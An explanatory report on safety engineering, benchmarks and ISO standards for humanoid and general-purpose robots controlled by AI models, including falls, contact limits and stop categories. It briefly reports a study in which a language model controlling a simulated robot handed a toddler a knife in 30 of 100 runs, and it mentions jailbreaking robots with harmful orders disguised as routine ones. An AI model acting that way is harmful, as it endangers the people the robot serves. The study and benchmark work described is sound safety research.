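# Safety standards, security benchmarks and audits for humanoid and general-purpose robots driven by AI models

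## How robots driven by language models work and how their safety is checked

A humanoid robot is built roughly like a person, with legs, a trunk, two arms and hands. General-purpose robots, a wider class that also includes wheeled machines with arms, are not programmed in advance for one fixed job. Most robots in use still repeat a sequence that an engineer wrote, or copy the movements of a remote operator. In newer robots, an AI model replaces the written sequence or the operator. The owner says an ordinary sentence, and the model works out what to do and, in some designs, how to move every joint.

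Engineers developed robot safety methods for machines whose movements they knew in advance. A welding arm repeats the same path all day, so a fence around that path protects people nearby. Engineers can't predict the path of a robot told to "tidy up in here", and a fence would keep it out of the room where its owner wants it.

A humanoid robot is standing beside a kitchen counter when a person in a chair two metres away asks it for a cup of hot water from the counter. This request, trivial for a human helper, requires a heavy two-legged machine to carry scalding water and hand it over with its fingers within centimetres of the person's.

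### From the request to the motors

The robot first records speech with a microphone and takes pictures with its cameras. Software turns the speech into text. How the robot uses the text and pictures depends on its design.

One option is a *planner*, a language model that breaks an instruction into steps for other software to carry out. Here the steps might be to walk to the counter, grasp the cup, walk to the chair, hold the cup out, and let go once the person has it. Byrne and Xia (2025), in *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, describe a Google planner that works by calling functions. The model writes the name of a function and its settings (grasp, cup, by the handle), and an ordinary program runs the function. A planner can also write control code itself. In an example from Google DeepMind (2025), an earlier model in the series picks a two-finger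 grasp for a mug's handle and a safe path towards it.

The other option is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. It can do this without first producing a list of steps. Developers teach such a model mostly by example. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's creator explains that somebody steers the robot through a task by remote control hundreds of times, and the developers then train a model on the recordings.

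Either way, the result is a stream of movement commands, such as a target angle for the left elbow. On a humanoid, these usually go to a whole-body controller, a program that coordinates legs, trunk and arms so that the robot can reach for the cup without falling over. For example, LocoManiLab, a Chinese test framework for humanoids, runs at 50 commands a second and covers 29 body joints and 14 hand targets on the Unitree G1, according to *联合宇树！中国电信孵化的具身公司，打造了一套人形机器人新考题* (刘, 2026). At the lowest level, each joint has its own small controller, which adjusts the motor until the joint reaches its target.

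The robot also has safety circuits, such as an emergency stop and a speed limit near people. Engineers call each of these a *safety function*, meaning a machine function whose failure would directly raise the risk of injury, and they deliberately keep it separate from the AI model. The speed limiter measures how fast the arm is moving and intervenes at the limit, regardless of what the model has commanded.

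To some extent, the model can already do this job itself. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that Google DeepMind's newer planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can notice people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close, which Parada calls a key requirement in collaborative safety standards. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the same kind of feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". This limitation matters because standards require both the stop and evidence of how rarely it fails, and engineers commonly demand less than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation. A model that stops the robot nineteen times out of twenty is a helpful addition to an emergency stop but cannot replace it.

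If the robot had to halt whenever a person was near, it could not hand over the cup, so near the chair, limits on its speed and force have to protect the person. Stopping a walking robot also requires care, because it may fall if it loses power.

### Where each design can fail

When a robot uses a planner and a fixed set of skills, engineers can test each skill separately, cap its speed, and read the plan before the robot moves. Failures tend to occur when the plan doesn't fit the actual situation. The planner may choose the wrong cup, put the steps in the wrong order, or use a "carry" skill designed for boxes to move a cup of water. The robot can then spill the water even though every skill performs exactly as it did in testing.

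In RoboColiseum, a simulated contest, four general-purpose models controlled robots through the same software. 新智元 reported in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* that one model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it clumsily. Once the testers added a hint to use the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands. The testers also removed parts of the control software to see how performance changed. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6. Without a record of earlier steps, the robot put a block into a box in two of four layouts, while the complete system succeeded in all four. Four layouts is a tiny sample, but in both failures the robot already held the block and kept repeating the same placing movement.

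Planners are also slow. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, attributes the long pauses between commands to the models' thinking time and to internet speed. It also warns that such control may be less reliable than established robot systems, which matters most where safety is at stake. A robot walking at half a metre a second crosses the two metres to the chair in four seconds. If a child runs in and the planner needs two seconds to respond, the robot will walk another metre before it reacts.

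Planners also make timing errors. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports a test in which the planner has to find the key moment in a task, such as when to stop pouring coffee into a cup. It reached 91.3% accuracy, and its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. If a kettle pours 50 millilitres a second, stopping that late would pour about a fifth of an ordinary cup too much, which could scald someone if the water is hot.

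A VLA avoids some of these problems. It can correct its grip in mid-movement and cope with a cup that no skill programmer foresaw. But it leaves much less to inspect. A person reading a list of joint angles cannot tell that the robot is about to give boiling water to a toddler. The model's competence also depends heavily on what its demonstrations covered. In the LocoManiLab tests, which ran twelve models on household tasks, XR-1 completed 80.2% of the tasks it had seen in training. 刘 reports that it completed only 25.2% on unfamiliar tasks and 8.2% in unfamiliar scenes. A buyer's kitchen is an unfamiliar scene unless someone has collected data there, so a success rate from the developer's own laboratory is weak evidence of how the robot will perform in the buyer's home.

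Many current systems combine the two designs. In Google DeepMind's system, the planner watches the room, sends each step to the VLA and tracks progress. This lets engineers check a step before the robot carries it out, and Parada describes a benchmark that measures, among other things, whether the planner refuses unsafe calls. Combining them also adds a way to fail, because the planner has to judge from camera images whether the VLA completed the step.

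How a language model is connected to a robot can matter as much as which model is used. In tests that predate the models of autumn 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but completed real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. A test result therefore applies to the whole robot, including the software between the model and the hardware, and does not carry over to another robot just because it uses the same model.

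### Hazard, risk and the order of protection

In safety engineering, a *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as the hot water or the robot's weight. *Risk* combines how severe the harm would be with how probable it is. ISO 12100, the basic international standard on machine safety, divides that probability into how often people are exposed, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether the person could avoid the harm. Somebody sitting in a deep armchair with a robot leaning over them could not easily avoid it.

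Suppose a robot brings someone ten hot drinks a day and spills one in every 250 on them. That causes about 15 scalds a year. If the kettle stops heating at 40°C, the robot still spills about 15 drinks a year, but they are not hot enough to scald.

This is why engineers reduce risk in a set order. They first change the design to remove or reduce the hazard, for example by using cooler water, a cup with a lid, or a side table where the robot can put the cup down instead of handing it over. They then add guards and protective functions, such as the speed limit or a stop when the arm meets resistance. Warnings come last, such as a spoken "careful, it's hot" or a line in the manual about children. Measures that depend on less going right come first. A lid works even if the camera is dirty and the person is asleep. A speed limit needs working sensors, and a warning needs someone who hears it, understands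 it and can still move out of the way.

It is not obvious where an AI model's learned caution belongs in this order. It does not remove the hazard, and nobody can yet give it a proven failure rate, as they would for a protective function. It is probably best treated as a way to make dangerous situations rarer, while the lid and the speed limiter must still work when it fails. Such failures are not hard to produce. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put five of Anthropic's Claude models through six everyday situations, first as written questions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always gave safe answers to the written questions, but in the simulation one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so 30% is not an estimate of the rate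 in real homes. The result does undercut the assumption that a model that gives the right answer in text will act on it when it has to navigate a room.

A robot can harm the person in the chair in several ways. The most obvious is *physical failure*, such as a slipped grip, a broken sensor or a fall. In *malicious use*, somebody turns the robot against people or property, perhaps by breaking into its software or simply by wording a harmful order so that it looks routine. Google DeepMind released a benchmark for such disguised orders in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). *Physical hallucination* is an action or report by a robot that is based on an object, state or result not present in its surroundings. For example, the robot might mistake a fold in the blanket for an open hand and let go of the cup, or announce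 that it has delivered the water while the cup is still on the counter.

### Standards, benchmarks, certificates and audits

Companies use these four words loosely, and a reader can easily take one for another.

- A *standard* is a set of agreed requirements, which a committee of experts writes and a standards body publishes. For the cup, the committee might require the arm to stay below a certain speed within reach of a person, and the maker to show how reliable the speed limiter is.
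- A *benchmark* is a repeatable test with a score. Testers might ask for the cup 100 times in different rooms and count 93 deliveries without a spill.
- A *certificate* is an outside body's statement that a product conforms to stated requirements. Its inspectors might test the speed limiter on this type of robot and confirm in writing that it meets the standard.
- An *audit* is a systematic examination of a product, process or organisation against stated criteria, with a recorded finding. An auditor might go through the maker's files and find that nobody repeated the spill tests after the last software update.

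A robot with a valid certificate for its emergency stop and speed limiter could still hand boiling water to a three-year-old while moving well within the speed limit. The certificate doesn't cover the robot's judgement, because the inspectors examined only those two safety functions.

A robot can also be unsafe even if its AI model understands physical danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues) tests whether AI models grasp everyday facts about such danger, for example that a hot cup of coffee should not go to a child. A model could get all of these facts right while the robot it controls has a broken wire behind its stop button.

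A benchmark score also has no pass mark until somebody sets one. Making 93 out of 100 deliveries without a spill would be a fine result with cold water but an alarming one with boiling water. A standard can prescribe a benchmark as its test method. Auditors can accept benchmark scores as evidence, and so can reviewers of a *safety case*, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Even then, the result applies only to the requirements that were checked and the version of the robot that was tested.

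### What the robots could do in late 2026

On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented Google DeepMind's latest VLA and the best-known factory result. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik, Apollo 2 humanoids picked loose metal brackets out of bins and packed them into containers for the production line, with 96% success. The trial ran at plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). A planner followed the overall workflow while the VLA moved the arms and hands.

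This is real work on production lines, though still a proof of concept. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 pointed out in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the pace of the line. The number of attempts determines how precise the success rate is. With 24 successes in 25 tries, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 80% to nearly 100%, while with 960 in 1,000 it would be close to 96%. The figure also measures capability rather than safety, since it would be the same whether the robot put every failed bracket in the wrong container or threw one across the hall.

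Researchers now also let general-purpose language models drive humanoids, at least in simulation. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested such models on ten household and industrial tasks, using a simulated Unitree G1. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. Because the scenes are new, the score is a better guide to how a model would perform in an unfamiliar kitchen than a score on familiar tasks would be. The test again measures capability, and errors such as spills cause no real injuries in simulation.

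These numbers will probably date quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks robot-control systems across many benchmarks and counts a task as saturated once the best system manages it in at least four out of five tries. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of saturated tasks rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. In November 2026, general language models held the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. But in the RoboColiseum contest a month earlier, 新智元 reported, the specialised system Paimon beat all four general models at general handling tasks, which include opening doors and pouring. Robots also remained slow, and most tasks on real machines remained unsolved.

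## Why switching off a walking robot does not make it safe

The emergency stop on an industrial robot arm cuts power to the motors and applies brakes to the joints. The arm stays where it is because its base is bolted to the floor. A humanoid isn't bolted down, and it stays upright only because its motors correct its balance many times a second, which engineers call *actively controlled stability*. If someone presses the emergency stop while the robot is leaning over a seated person to hand them a cup, it may fall on them.

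### Safe states and performance levels

Safety functions such as the emergency stop and the speed limiter protect people by putting the machine into a *safe state*, a condition in which it no longer endangers anyone. Switching off a kettle puts it in a safe state, but a standing humanoid needs power to balance and can fall on someone if it is switched off.

Engineers usually treat a fixed robot arm as safe when it is braked and unpowered. Prather and Keller (2025) explain in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report from a study group at the engineering association IEEE, that a humanoid can still fall in this state. If it freezes in mid-stride, its joints lock, but its weight may no longer be above its feet, and then it topples. The study group advises assuming that a locked pose is unstable.

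A safety function also has to work when someone needs it. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related controls on machines, grades this reliability in five *performance levels*, from a to e, each with a maximum rate of dangerous failures per hour. An emergency stop fails dangerously if it does nothing when pressed, but halting the robot for no reason is only a nuisance.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | In continuous operation, less than one every |
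|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 years |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | 11 years |
| c | 3 in 1,000,000 | 38 years |
| d | 1 in 1,000,000 | 114 years |
| e | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1,140 years |

The industrial robot standard ISO 10218 typically requires level d for the functions that guard against the worst risks. Germany's accident insurers want the same level for robots that work without fences, according to DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017). They also require category 3, under which a single fault must not disable the function. This usually means two channels that check each other, so if a wire breaks in one, the other still stops the arm.

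These grades suit parts such as relays and speed sensors, which wear out at rates engineers can estimate, but they suit balance much less well. A humanoid can fall with every part in working order, because the floor is wet or a dog runs into it. How often that happens depends on the robot's surroundings, so a failure rate per hour doesn't describe it. Prather and Keller compare the problem to self-driving cars, for which a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but still can't cope with a situation. In September 2025 their group knew of no test method that could validate balance as a safety function, despite considerable research on physical safety. Most of the 121 studies reviewed in Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) dealt with physical safety, including control methods for coping with falls. ISO began writing a safety standard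 for balancing industrial robots in July 2025, on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*.

### How much energy a fall releases

The IEEE group gives the average humanoid as 163 cm tall and 66 kg in weight. To estimate what happens when such a robot falls, one can treat it as a uniform rod that tips over around its feet. Its centre of mass starts 0.815 metres above the floor and ends at floor level, so the energy released is

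E = mgh = 66 × 9.81 × 0.815 ≈ 530 joules.

All of this goes into rotation. For a rod of length L turning about one end, the top reaches the floor at

v = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.63) ≈ 7 metres per second,

or about 25 km/h. The same robot walking at half a metre a second carries ½mv², which is about 8 joules. A limiter that halves its walking speed therefore removes six joules and leaves the 530 untouched.

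The calculation treats the robot as a uniform rod, but in a real humanoid a heavy battery in the chest raises the centre of mass and heavy legs lower it. If the knees buckle, the robot slumps and its head lands more slowly. The feet may slide, friction in the joints absorbs some energy, and a working controller may make the robot take a step or put out an arm. The calculation also assumes that the robot falls all the way to the floor, whereas it would hit somebody in a chair partway down. That impact would be slower, but if the top of the rod hits a head 1.2 metres above the floor, it is still moving at about 3.6 metres per second and the fall has released about 140 joules.

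People nearby have little time to get out of the way. A rod of this length that starts with a lean of five degrees reaches the floor in about 1.2 seconds. An agile adult might manage to step aside, but somebody dozing in an armchair won't, and a planner that needs two seconds to respond will be too late. Prather and Keller also worry that a robot of more than 60 kg can trap whatever is underneath it after the fall, and they mention pets, toddlers and elderly people.

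### Stopping without falling

One alternative is to keep the power on long enough for the robot to stop properly. Machine safety standards distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down, and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on after the machine has stopped. Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot from the American company Agility Robotics, has a category 1 stop, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. This was an advance for the company, because as late as the third generation of Digit, a remote emergency stop was the only safety function of this kind, according to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*.

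Keeping the power on does not help if the fault is in the power supply. A category 1 stop also ends with the motors off, so the robot must by then be in a position it can hold without them, such as sitting rather than standing upright.

In September 2026, Agility announced that its newest model, Digit 5, detects people and responds by avoiding them, stopping or sitting down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. When the robot lowers itself under power, its motors absorb energy that a fall would have delivered to the floor or to a person. The lower position also leaves it with less potential energy, which is proportional to the height of its centre of mass. But the robot has to detect the person in time, its leg motors have to work, and it needs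 free floor to sit on. A video of one successful kneel doesn't show how often the robot succeeds.

A robot with a wide wheeled base and a battery mounted low stays upright when the power goes, so the emergency stop works almost as it does on a fixed arm. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), humanoids with legs are less predictable near people than similar machines on wheels, and a bigger safety risk. A wheeled robot can still tip if it holds a heavy load too far out, and one that balances on two wheels needs power to stay up, just as a walking robot does. Wheels also can't climb stairs. But for carrying a cup across a flat living room, legs seem to add nothing that would justify the risk of a fall.

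The oldest alternative is to keep people away from the robot. Earlier versions of Digit had to work behind physical barriers, which kept people safe but made large fleets impractical. In a Bloomberg story reprinted by Claims Journal, Agility's chief business officer complained about having to surround each of 150 robots with plexiglass. Sensors can replace the plexiglass with an invisible boundary. Prather and Keller give the example of a zone whose radius equals the robot's height, extended in the direction the robot is moving, but stress that they are not proposing it as a rule. The radius would be 1.63 metres for the average humanoid. A chair two metres away is outside the zone while the robot stands still at the counter, but the robot has to come closer than 1.63 metres to hand someone a cup.

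The study group also suggests that a robot near a person should hold a pose from which it would fall away from them if it lost power. This is difficult during a handover, because the outstretched arm and the cup shift the robot's weight towards the person's chair. Putting the cup on the side table mentioned earlier avoids this problem, provided that the robot steps back out of falling range before the person reaches for the cup, but it doesn't work for someone who can't reach the table.

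### How hard a robot may touch a person

Robots that have to work within reach of people will eventually touch them. The main reference for such contact is ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016. One of its methods, *power and force limiting*, allows contact as long as the force and pressure stay below limits for each part of the body. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) report in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2 adopted these limits unchanged. The revision did drop the idea of a "collaborative robot". Only an application can now be collaborative, so the same arm may be acceptable holding a sponge and unacceptable holding a screwdriver.

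The specification distinguishes *quasi-static contact*, in which the robot can clamp a body part against something, such as a hand against a table, from *transient contact*, in which the body part is free to recoil. For most of the body, the permitted force is twice as high in transient contact as in quasi-static contact. In DGUV's table, this doubling does not apply to the skull, forehead and face.

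To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot part has an effective mass m_R, the body part has an effective mass m_H, and the spring, with stiffness k, represents the tissue. The tissue squeezes until both masses move at the same speed. At that moment the spring has taken up ½μv² of energy, where v is the speed at which they met and μ is the *reduced mass*, given by 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H. A spring under force F holds F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the permitted speed:

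v = F / √(μk).

Suppose the robot's arm has 5 kg of moving parts and the cup of water weighs 0.5 kg. The specification's rule of thumb sets m_R at half the moving mass plus the load, which makes 3 kg. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the values for the chest: a force of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kg. The reduced mass comes to 2.79 kg. If the arm bumps the chest and the person can recoil, the force limit doubles to 280 newtons, and

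v = 280 / √(2.79 × 25,000) ≈ 1.06 metres per second.

The limit for the face is 65 newtons, with no doubling, and the tissue is three times as stiff, so the same arm may move at only about 0.18 metres per second. This lower speed matters for someone sitting in a chair, because their face is at roughly the height of the robot's hand. DGUV goes further and wants the layout of the workplace to rule out contact with the head. That is feasible at a workbench, where engineers decide where the arm can reach, but not in a living room, where the person might lean forward to take the cup.

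A small contact area or heavy moving parts also lower the permitted speed. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) calculates the limits for a chest impact from an arm with 23.9 kg of moving parts that touches only one square centimetre of skin. The pressure limit then allows 240 newtons instead of 280, and the permitted speed drops to 0.50 metres per second. Speed limits are stricter still for clamping. For two industrial arms that could pin a hand to a table, *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) calculates limits of 0.13 and 0.16 metres per second, half the speeds permitted when the hand is free.

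The formula looks more exact than the data behind it. Researchers in Mainz pressed on 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful. According to DGUV, the pressure limits are the third quartile of those results, so about three quarters of the participants had begun to feel pain at or below the limit. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injury. A frail 85-year-old is a likely owner of a household robot, and testing healthy adults does not guarantee that the limits suit such a person. ISO warned in 2016 that it expected the values to change in future editions. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute that has worked on new limits, calls the existing ones preliminary and cautions that combining new limits with the old stiffness values would produce wrong test results, which could endanger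 workers.

### What the limits leave out for a humanoid

ISO/TS 15066 covers only industrial robots, and DGUV's guidance explicitly excludes household and service robots. A manufacturer can use the specification's numbers for a home humanoid, but the specification doesn't establish that they are sufficient there.

The method assumes an arm on a stable base that touches a person at a place engineers can predict and measure. A humanoid can bump somebody with a knee, an elbow, its head, or several of these at once, and the gaps behind its joints can catch a finger. Prather and Keller call the contact limits for humanoids "completely unknown", because nobody has worked out how force and energy spread over such contacts. They also object to applying the limits to passers-by, because the specification was written for workers who share a task with the robot and expect to be touched.

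If one applies the formula anyway to a robot walking into someone's chest, the permitted speed is about 0.35 metres per second if all 66 kg count as effective mass, or about 0.42 if only half does, as in the rule for arms. Even the slow walk of 0.5 metres per second in the earlier example exceeds both limits.

A fall is far outside the range. *An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines* expresses the same limits as a cap on energy. For a chest that is free to move, the cap is about 1.6 joules. The falling rod has released about 140 joules by the time its top reaches the height of a seated person's head. If a tenth of that energy went into someone's chest, it would be about nine times the cap. Afterwards the robot lies on top of the person. Its full weight is about 650 newtons, and the limit for a clamped chest is 140 newtons.

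The load also matters. DGUV considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for this kind of collaboration because their inertia usually pushes the contact over the limit. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* notes that sharp shapes aren't allowed on the surface of a collaborative robot. A household robot that may not hold anything sharp can't put knives on a table. The formula also has no term for temperature, so the permitted speed is the same for a cup of boiling water as for a cup of cold water.

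### What is known about accidents

Dramatic footage is a poor guide to how often humanoids hurt people. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a clip of a Chinese robot that slammed into a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks. The clip is good evidence that a crash can produce sparks, but not that anyone was hurt, and a robot training for a contest faces very different demands from one carrying a cup.

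Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* mentions another video, of a humanoid having a "meltdown", which Melonee Wise of Agility used to illustrate how faulty motors or sensors could lead to uncontrolled movements. Viewers can't tell the cause from the video, because a faulty sensor, the control software or an operator's mistake could all produce similar footage. To confirm an accident, investigators would need the robot's logs, the positions of the people nearby and a medical record of any injury. Court allegations, such as those in a former safety engineer's lawsuit against the robot maker Figure AI, are a different kind of evidence.

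Workplace robots in general have caused injuries, fires and some deaths, as Tangermann notes, but those cases don't yield an accident rate for humanoids. The early deployments don't yield one either. Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation at customers' sites, but the Digits before the fifth generation had to stay behind barriers, so a clean record there would mostly show that the barriers worked. Wise said before the launch of Digit 5 that there were "zero" humanoids that could safely share a space with people. That was a rival maker's view of its competitors, but it also covered the maker's own product and was unlikely to help sell robots.

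### Can a small controller contain the AI model?

Many engineers want to let the AI model decide what to do and have a small, separate safety controller enforce the limits, because nobody can test a large neural network to performance level d. If a robot ran for 65,000 hours without a dangerous error, that would rule out only error rates above roughly one in 22,000 hours, at the usual 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above one in a million hours would take three million hours without an error. A hundred robots running day and night would need more than three years to reach that total, and the developers would have to start again after every significant update to the model.

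The next step in the argument is that the model can injure someone only through the robot's body. Whatever the model outputs, the danger shows up in a few quantities that sensors can measure, such as joint speed, force at the wrist or distance to the nearest person. A program that compares these with fixed limits can be short enough for engineers to examine every line. If the program has its own sensors and can override the commands to the motors, the arm will stay within the limits however wrong the model is.

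Digit works partly on this principle. It has a separate safety computer whose functions meet performance level d, according to Automation World. The Italian company Generative Bionics also combines AI with independent safety controls. Its chief executive, Daniele Pucci, says in Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) that being clever on average is different from being safe in the worst case. DGUV's rules for measuring contact forces follow the same logic. Testers may not count any limit on speed or force that isn't a safety function, which would exclude an AI model's learned tendency to move gently near people. They must either switch such a limit off or assume the worst case.

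The argument seems to me essentially right for a fixed arm that might hit someone hard, and it would be strange to give up such a simple protection because it doesn't cover everything.

A simple controller that cuts the power when something looks wrong would make a humanoid fall, which is the accident it should prevent. Keeping a two-legged robot upright takes sensing, prediction and planning, so the program that prevents falls can't be short.

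The controller also needs data on where people are. Digit 5 detects them with AI algorithms, and Nvidia supplies the computer and software platform for the detection system. The safety function that is meant to make a neural network's errors harmless therefore relies partly on a neural network itself. Engineers can test this network more thoroughly than one that runs a household, because detecting people is a much narrower task. Agility and Nvidia plan to check Digit's safety software and AI components against functional safety standards before an outside body certifies the robot, according to Controls, Drives & Automation's *physical AI Full stack safety*.

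Attempts to make robots faster within the contact limits have a similar problem. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose control software that makes an arm respond to a push as if it were lighter, which lowers m_R in the formula and raises the permitted speed. If the software fails, the arm regains its full effective mass while still moving at the higher speed. The software is therefore also a safety function and needs the same proof of reliability as the speed limiter.

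The hot water is a harder test, because it can injure someone even when the robot stays within its force and speed limits. Suppose the controller works perfectly. The robot keeps its balance, and its arm approaches at less than 0.18 metres per second without touching anyone. Then the AI model misclassifies a fold in the blanket as a hand and opens the robot's fingers. The water spills into the person's lap, although every quantity the controller measures stayed within its limits.

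The controller can even cause the spill. If it stops a hand moving at half a metre a second within a tenth of a second, the hand decelerates at 5 metres per second squared. Under steady deceleration at that rate, the water's surface would tilt by about 27 degrees and rise two centimetres at the rim of a cup eight centimetres wide. Real sloshing is more complicated, but a full cup would very probably spill. A robot that drops to its knees whenever a person comes close would be worse.

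Engineers could give the controller more sensor data. Generative Bionics' robot has a skin that senses temperature as well as force and contact. With that data, a controller could keep a hot cup level, brake the arm gently while holding it, and open the fingers only once a table carries the cup's weight. It could follow these rules without being able to recognize a person's lap. However, the rules depend on heat reaching the sensor, and a vacuum-insulated mug full of boiling water feels cool on the outside.

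## Which safety standards apply to which robot

The contact limits and stop categories described above come from standards for machines in factories. A humanoid that looks like a factory robot may fall under a different standard, because scope depends on what the maker intends the robot to do and where. Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, starts from the robot's use and location. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) advises buyers to decide where the robot will work, on what tasks and around whom before they talk to a manufacturer. Otherwise they may choose the wrong standard.

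Which safety standard applies to a robot depends on where it is used. If a robot carries a cup of hot water two metres to a seated person, a factory standard applies when that person is a technician in a factory, and a service-robot standard applies when they are a visitor in a hospital corridor or a grandmother in her living room. Neither standard covers everything that could hurt the person.

ISO, the international standards body, numbers the stages of developing a standard. A working group prepares a draft (stage 20), a committee reviews it (30), national standards bodies comment and vote on it (40 and 50), and ISO publishes it (60). Manufacturers can design robots to meet a draft, but its requirements may still change. In June 2026, four of the relevant documents were drafts.

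| Standard | What it covers | Main gaps for a humanoid | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | Hazards of moving around, places open to the public | Published in February 2025 |
| R15.06-2025 | The US version of ISO 10218 | The same | Published in September 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that need power to balance | Homes and public places, robots that an operator steers at all times | Committee draft (30.20), June 2026 |
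| ISO 26058-1 | Other industrial mobile robots | Balancing robots, homes and public places | Working draft (20.60), June 2026 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | Factories, medical uses | 2014 edition in force, revision in final approval (50.00), June 2026 |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Robots that ISO 10218 or ISO 13482 already covers | Working draft (20.60), June 2026 |

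### In the factory

ISO 10218 is the main standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers its installation in a particular application. The 2025 edition took nearly eight years to complete, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The new edition makes explicit the safety function requirements that the previous one implied, sorts robots into new classes with matching test methods, and adds cybersecurity requirements where an intrusion could affect safety.

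Under that article, a reader asked whether a humanoid could ever count as an industrial robot. Another reader, Akshay Chalana, replied that it could, because the definition now includes manipulators on a mobile platform, which the previous edition had excluded, but that the standard doesn't cover the platform's movement. ISO likewise explains in its proposal for a new standard, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility. In effect, ISO 10218 covers a humanoid's upper body but not the risk that its legs give way.

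The US version, R15.06-2025, has the same gap because it is the national adoption of both parts, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). It also introduces the term "monitored standstill" for what was called a "safety-rated monitored stop", in which the robot keeps its power and a safety function checks that it doesn't move. The new name fits a bolted-down arm better than a humanoid, which sways as it balances. A committee that wanted to use this function for a walking robot would have to decide how much swaying to allow. A third part, for companies that use robot cells, was due later in 2025, according to Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *New U.S. Standard Sets Benchmark for Industrial Robot Safety* (2025).

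ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover legged robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* gives the standard's scope as industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability and any number of legs, wheels and arms. A robot dog and a machine balancing on two wheels therefore fall under the same standard as a humanoid. An "industrial environment" is any workplace that excludes the public or restricts public access.

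The committee was reviewing the draft in June 2026. In September, Le Fil Robotique reported that the standard still had no announced publication date. The three-year timetable that Novanta described would end in mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel project to adopt the text as a European standard, which began in January 2026. Part 2, on installing these robots in particular applications, will follow separately, so a factory that buys a humanoid as soon as Part 1 appears will have requirements for the robot but less guidance on setting up the workspace around it.

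Some of the draft's exclusions matter for the cup:

- It leaves out robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. If somebody with a headset steers every step, the robot is out of scope, although it falls just as hard. A robot that walks by itself and calls a person only when it gets stuck seems to be in scope.
- It does not cover hazards from loads "the nature of which can lead to dangerous situations", such as molten metal or acid. Hot water isn't among the examples, and most engineers would probably treat a cup of tea as an ordinary load. But the wording is loose enough for a maker to argue that scalds are somebody else's problem.
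- It assumes that the public stays out. On a factory's open day, the same robot on the same floor may be outside the standard.

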